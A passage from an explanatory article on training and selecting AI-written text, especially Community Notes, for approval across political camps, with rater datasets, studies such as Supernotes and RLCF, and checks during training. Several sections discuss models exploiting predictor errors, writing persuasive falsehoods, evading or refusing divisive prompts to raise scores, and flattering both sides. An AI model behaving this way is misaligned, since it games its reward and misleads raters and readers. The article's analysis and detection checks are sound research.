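A 10–0 vote gives a margin m of 1, a 7–3 vote gives 0.4, and an even split gives 0. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), where σ is the Bradley–Terry function. The correlation between the model's predictions and people's estimates of popularity rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers, but hardly changed on prompts with one right answer.

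The test used only 150 pairs, and a language model produced the votes used to compute the margins. The formula also handles contested labels poorly. When the margin is zero, the loss still falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, so an evenly split pair still trains the model to prefer one response. Giving such pairs a soft label of 50% avoids this.

Equal rewards are not always a good outcome either. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who wants a formal response and another who wants a casual one. A pooled model scores the two responses about equally and satisfies neither user. For differences of taste like this, personalization makes more sense than any of the four options.

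### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The axis follows length or tone | Style divides the raters more than values do | Compare g with word count among responses to the same prompt |
| Scores change when one camp is resampled | Too few ratings from that camp | Redraw that camp's raters at random, with repeats allowed, and fit again |
| Nearly everything is undecided | One-sided responses, a question about preference or a threshold copied from notes | See whether the uncontroversial calibration items pass |

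Raters can be divided over length even if they show no overall preference for longer responses. In Eldagla and colleagues' data, the response with more words won 50.8% of the time. This could mean that length hardly mattered, or that about half the raters always chose the longer response and the other half always chose the shorter one. In the second case, length would be the main axis, and comparing g with word count would reveal this. Limiting the length of responses, as PRISM did, reduces this risk in advance.

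Resampling raters will always change some verdicts. With ten raters from each camp and 70% approval in both, redrawing one camp typically moves a response's score by about 0.06. Verdict changes are normal for scores that close to the threshold, but frequent changes further away suggest that a few raters are deciding the results.

### Public datasets with rater identities

A developer can rehearse the procedure on public data before paying for a panel, but only some datasets have enough overlap.

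| Dataset | Raters | What they judged | Raters per item | Enough overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 68,371 responses, scored from 1 to 100 | 1 | No |
| DICES-350 | 123, or 104 after quality checks | Safety of 350 conversations | All of them | Yes |
| DICES-990 | 173 | Safety of 990 conversations | 60–70 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Partly |

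PRISM has the most suitable topics, because it asked participants to discuss their values and controversial issues. But participants wrote their own prompts, so nobody else rated the same responses. Shenfeld and colleagues worked around this by adding AI-generated preferences until each prompt had 50. Their results therefore depend on how well AI models imitate people, and are weak evidence about camps among real people. The responses are also dated, because they came from models at the frontier in 2023 (*PRISM-X*, 2026).

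DICES is the best dataset for testing how many ratings to collect per conversation. A developer can fit the model to all 104 ratings of each conversation in DICES-350, then refit it to a random 20 of them and count how many verdicts change. However, DICES covers a narrower subject. Its raters judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe in conversations designed to provoke unsafe ones, and only 14% of the conversations were about politics.

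Community Alignment is the closest match to ordinary preference data, and its annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each. The prompts with at least ten annotators exceed the minimum of five ratings used for notes, but they provide little evidence about each response. Fitting a set of four responses means estimating six free values, three for q and three for g, so ten choices provide fewer than two per value, while the example panel provides ten ratings per value for each response. A developer should therefore start with the prompts with the most annotators and use the dataset to look for a stable axis before relying on the scores of individual responses.

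## Training and selecting text on cross-group approval

A model in training keeps generating new responses, far more than a human panel could rate, so a developer who wants to reward bridging has to predict each response's bridging score from its text.

### Scoring text that nobody has rated

A developer can train a model to read a response and output its bridging score directly, or to predict individual ratings first. In the second approach, the model takes the text and one rater's fitted viewpoint and leniency, and estimates how that rater would rate the text. The developer collects these predictions for many past raters from both camps and calculates the bridging score from them as if they were real ratings.

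Predicting individual ratings makes better use of the data, because a response with 20 ratings provides 20 training examples instead of one. It also gives an expected approval rate for each camp, and the developer can change the mix of raters without retraining. But an error in one camp's predicted approval rate also makes the score wrong. Suppose two camps are the same size and 60% of each would approve a draft. Under the earlier worked example's assumptions, the draft's true score is 0.35, below the 0.40 threshold. If the predictor overestimates approval in one camp by 15 percentage points, the predicted score is 0.41 and the draft passes.

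### Supernotes

In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a predictor of this kind for Community Notes. On 91% of posts with a proposed note, no note had received enough support to appear. The researchers suspected that many of these notes contained useful context but were one-sided or incomplete. A Supernote is an AI-written note that combines several of them.

For each post, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 100 drafts from different selections of the undecided notes. A simulated jury then scored the drafts. The researchers drew the jurors at random from real contributors and described each one with two numbers, one for viewpoint and one for leniency. They also converted the post and the draft into 512 numbers each, which roughly summarize a text's meaning. A neural network trained on 2.1 million past ratings took all 1,026 numbers and estimated each juror's chances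 of choosing "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful".

The program drew each juror's rating at random according to those chances. Using each juror's most likely rating instead would inflate the scores. If every juror has a 60% chance of approving a draft, the most likely rating is "helpful" for all of them. Approval then rises from 60% to 100%, and the score in the worked example rises from 0.35 to 0.70. The program calculated each draft's bridging score from the simulated ratings and kept the draft with the highest score. Filters removed drafts that were biased or speculative, ran past 280 characters, or added links that were not in the original notes.

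The jury was tested on real notes it had not seen. It identified the highest-scoring note on 70% of posts, about twice as often as chance, but on only 49% of posts with more than three notes. Choosing the best of 100 similar drafts is probably harder.

In the main experiment, 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts without knowing which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. However, the design favoured the Supernotes. The existing notes were chosen from those that had not reached Helpful status an hour after the third note appeared, and the researchers included only posts on which the simulated jury had scored the Supernote above 0.40 and above the existing note.

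To measure what the jury contributed, a follow-up had 20 participants compare the Supernote with a randomly chosen draft, and they preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, this result and the earlier one imply that a random draft would beat the best existing note about 65% of the time. By this rough estimate, more than half of the Supernote's advantage came from having a language model combine the notes, and the rest came from choosing among drafts by predicted score.

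### From choosing drafts to training the writer

Supernotes left the language model unchanged and only chose among its drafts. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the predicted score as a training reward, in an approach called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF). A reward model would predict ratings from varied users, a program would combine these predictions into an expected bridging score, and reinforcement learning would adjust the language model to raise that score. Apart from the reward, the process is the same as standard RLHF.

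The paper is a proposal and reports no training. It identifies several risks. A model rewarded for the predicted scores of its notes might learn to write notes that are persuasive but false, backed by convincing evidence. Its style might converge on bland, "optimally inoffensive" writing. Human writers might lose interest, and volunteers might not be able to rate all the notes that AI can produce.

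Li and colleagues suggest countering blandness by also rewarding unusual styles, framings and lines of research. This would help with monotony, but a model could still avoid the point while writing in original ways. They suggest countering persuasive errors by giving raters an AI critic that looks for counter-evidence and an AI defender that answers it. That is more promising, since it gives raters a way to notice an error they would all have missed.

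X has since trained CN Grok, a version of its Grok model, to research and write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes training that used information about what people had previously found helpful, but doesn't specify the reward. CN Grok may have been rewarded for a high predicted bridging score, as in RLCF, or just trained on examples of successful notes. A second customized Grok model predicts whether the bridging algorithm will give a draft Helpful status.

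Other projects have used different methods to select for agreement across groups. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind published *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, one of the two papers Supernotes builds on. People wrote their opinions on political and moral questions, and a language model drafted statements that the group might accept. A reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft, and a formula combined the predictions to rank the drafts. Participants preferred the top-ranked statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time.

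DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024, added a round in which members criticized the first statement and the model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Both systems need each person's written opinion on the question at hand, whereas the jury in Supernotes needs only two numbers from a rater's history. Supernotes is therefore easier to apply to thousands of prompts, but it has much less information about why someone might object.

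Cross-group approval can also apply to an AI system's rules instead of its outputs. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya and colleagues had members of the US public discuss how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. They used bridging-based ranking to find points of agreement and GPT-4 to turn these into policy clauses. The final policies had 75–81% support overall and at least 70% in every demographic group measured, including both political parties. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes the successor project, in which Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders worked on joint statements.

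Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, also from 2023, trained a model. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules through Polis, and the researchers favoured rules with high group-informed consensus. An AI judged the model's responses against those rules during training. The resulting model showed less social bias than a comparison model and did equally well at language and mathematics. The public approved the rules, but no panel scored the responses. A rule such as "be balanced" may have support in both groups even if they disagree about which answers follow it.

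No published study appears to have trained a general assistant on a bridging score computed from human ratings. CN Grok is the closest case, but it only writes Community Notes, and human raters must still approve each note before the public sees it.

### AI note writers on X

That last condition makes Community Notes the largest running test of machine-written text under a bridging rule. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI writers through a public interface. According to an early count in Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes the public saw each day. By May 2026 the share had risen to half, as mentioned earlier. In June, X's own Community Writer, which uses CN Grok, wrote 52% by itself.

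Developers who use the interface are under pressure to raise the score, whether or not they train on it. A new writer first submits 50 test notes. At least 95% of these must have working links, and enough must score well on ClaimOpinion, a small open model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful notes, divided by all notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Of the 65 accounts that started the test, 32 went on to publish a note for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

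The Community Writer filters posts or drafts at nearly every step. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a Helpful note. CN Grok and the ordinary Grok 4.20 each research the post and write up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best from each. Several more models can then reject a draft. In June 2026, the largest feed held 682,889 posts. The first model kept 116,649 of them, the writers produced drafts for 76,787, and the last models let through notes on 8,981. Of those posts, 946 received a Helpful note.

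Selection continues after submission. Another model checks the ratings every minute, counting raters on each side and in the middle separately. It deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time. The Community Writer supplied 41% of proposed notes but received 22% of the ratings. However, a deleted note can't collect the later ratings that would show whether the deletion was a mistake.

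AI writers have helped X put notes on many more posts. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% between early September 2025 and late September 2026. Only AI writers had proposed notes on 42% of the posts with a Helpful note, and only people had on another 30%. The researchers work on the system they evaluated, and they measured success by raters' verdicts without separately checking the notes' accuracy.

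An outside evaluation was similarly favourable. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, covered 31,464 AI notes and 392,451 human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI notes became Helpful 18.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for human notes. For notes on politics, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. Among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes were Helpful.

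Purnell treats this last measure as a sign of quality, but it leaves out undecided notes, including those on which the camps disagreed. It also can't support the estimate that about 88% of the AI notes with too few ratings would become Helpful if more people rated them, because notes that get a verdict quickly are not a random sample of all notes.

The choice of posts may explain much of the gap between AI and human notes, because AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged as misleading, while people can write on any post. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On those posts, human notes became Helpful 18.0% of the time, twice the human average in Purnell's data, and AI notes 13.1% of the time.

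That comparison is in turn unfair to the AI, which had to wait for users to flag a post. Its notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The lead is real but modest, and most raters who saw both kinds of note on a post gave them the same rating.

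The AI notes' lead over human notes also came mostly from neutral and left-leaning raters, who rated them about 0.10 higher on the 0-to-1 scale. Right-leaning raters rated them only 0.01 higher. In the study's fitted curve, the AI's advantage falls to zero at a viewpoint of about 0.55 on the right, but not until about −1.0 on the left. The bridging rule allows such uneven support, so a higher score for machine-written text doesn't establish that both sides liked it more.

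Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that X launched Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and written suggestions. X's Keith Coleman described this as a way for models to learn continuously from the community.

Few of these notes have become Helpful so far. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions up to early May. Only 1.8% did, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. One likely reason is a shortage of ratings, since the typical collaborative note had five raters and most of them did not rate the next version. Scores rose on average from the first version to the last. Part of that increase may be chance, because X is more likely to replace a draft after a bad verdict, and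 an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one.

The kind of suggestion the AI accepted matters more for contested labels. It adopted 37.7% of criticisms of sources but only 1.2% of suggestions that expressed a value judgment. This is mostly sensible for fact-checking, but on a question about abortion, where the disagreement is over values, the same selection would discard most of the raters' input.

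### Does the score reward saying less?

The main worry about optimizing text for a predicted score is that it will become bland, but the evidence from notes is mildly reassuring. In Li and Bakker's study, raters who disliked a note complained about missing key points about as often for AI notes (38.4%) as for human notes (39.0%). The AI notes were also longer, averaging 36 words versus 27, and cited more sources.

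DeepMind's consensus statements also seem to have had some content. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of a statement, those members were more likely to reject it, whereas an empty statement would have suited them as well as anyone else. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments rated its statements as more informative than those written by human mediators. But these ratings concerned opinions, so they can't show whether a model would leave out an awkward fact.

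AI note writers' problems are closer to overconfidence. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young says his own bot "loves to say that something didn't happen" after seeing only a little research. Raters also often find AI notes unnecessary, in many cases because the AI corrected a joke. Among unfavourable ratings of notes on the same posts, 36.6% of those for AI notes included this complaint, compared with 25.7% of those for human notes. Purnell found the same pattern across all AI writers.

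Both studies suggest that AI notes do well because of their tone and sources. Raters called AI notes biased or speculative less often than human notes, but incorrect about as often. In Purnell's data, "incorrect" appeared in 31.9% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes and 31.6% of those of human notes. Li and Bakker's figures were 24.0% and 22.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures reflect raters' opinions, not checks of the facts.

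Li and Bakker found that the AI's sources had better ratings for factual reporting, 3.48 to 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5. This is a useful independent measure, but a note can misreport a good source. Their AI writer was also instructed to look for sources across the political spectrum and was not trained on the score, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained for thousands of steps to raise a predicted score.

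Evasion is harder to rule out. The Community Writer may decline to write, and each of its filters favours posts and drafts that should win agreement, so a false post that divides the camps is less likely to get an AI note. Purnell's figures for political notes suggest that AI writers don't avoid politics entirely, but the figures cover only notes the writers chose to submit. Collective Constitutional AI provides slight evidence about assistants. On contentious prompts, its model tended to reframe the issue in positive terms where the comparison model refused. These replies may be more helpful than refusals, but they may also be a friendlier way to avoid answering.

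A single answer for everyone can't tell each reader that they are right, but it can flatter both camps by praising their motives and calling every argument serious. If raters reward this flattery, the predictor will learn to score it highly. Nobody seems to have measured it.

The evidence for a gap between predicted and actual scores is clearer. The Supernotes in the main experiment all had predicted scores above 0.40, but their average score from participants was 0.32, which was still higher than the best existing notes' 0.24. Prediction error may explain only part of the shortfall, because each Supernote had only about five new ratings and the penalties may have pulled scores based on so few ratings towards zero.

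When a developer picks the draft with the highest predicted score, its true score will usually be lower than predicted, because the winner tends to be a draft that the predictor overrated. Suppose 100 drafts have an average true score of 0.25, and the true scores and prediction errors each typically vary by 0.05. The winning draft will have a predicted score of about 0.43 and a true score of about 0.34. Selection is limited by the number of drafts, but reinforcement learning can continue until the model writes in ways that no rater has judged, where the predictor's errors may be much larger.

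### Checks during training

The most important check is to collect new ratings at regular intervals during training, using raters from both camps whose ratings did not train the predictor. Each time, these raters can score the model's responses to the same set of prompts. If the predicted score keeps rising while the new raters' score stays flat or falls, the model is exploiting the predictor's mistakes and training should stop. With 200 prompts and 20 independent ratings each, the sampling error on the difference between two versions is about 0.01, so a change of 0.03 would be detectable. That takes 4,000 ratings per version, which the developer can afterwards use to improve the predictor.

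A cheaper check is to train a second predictor on different raters and use it only for testing. A large difference between the two predictors' scores suggests that the model has learned the first predictor's quirks. Agreement is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because two predictors that represent text in the same way can make the same mistakes.

Fresh raters can still approve a false answer, so accuracy needs a separate test that uses sources or specialists and ignores the ratings. The test should count omissions as well as errors. Suppose a good answer to a question about immigration contains five facts. One response gives four correctly and gets the fifth wrong, and another gives two correctly and leaves out the rest. The share of claims that are correct is 80% for the first response and 100% for the second. The share of the five facts that a reader would learn is 80% for the first and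 40% for the second. A model that is becoming vaguer will improve on the first measure and decline on the second.

Developers can also test the predictor before training by changing one date or number in each of a few hundred accurate answers. If the predicted scores hardly change, the reward does not protect against that kind of error. Summaries like those in Supernotes probably miss many such changes, since two texts that differ by one digit have nearly the same general meaning. X's Community Writer adds a check that doesn't depend on predicted approval. For posts with images or video, one of its models compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources and rejects a note about reused footage unless the footage matches exactly.

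Refusals and evasive answers should count in the average score. Suppose a model typically scores 0.50 on the easy half of a set of prompts and 0.30 on the divisive half, for an average of 0.40. If it stops answering the divisive half, its average on the prompts it still answers will be 0.50, though none of its answers has improved. The hit rates of AI note writers have the same weakness because they count only submitted notes. A developer should report refusal rates by subject on the same prompts before and after training, and have people mark answers that discuss the topic without answering the question.

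To test for flattery, the developer can take finished answers and add a sentence to each that praises both sides but contains no information. If the predicted score rises and new raters' scores don't, the predictor is at fault. If both rise, the raters are rewarding flattery, and a better predictor would only teach the model to flatter more effectively. The developer would then have to change the question put to raters, for example by asking what they learned from the answer.
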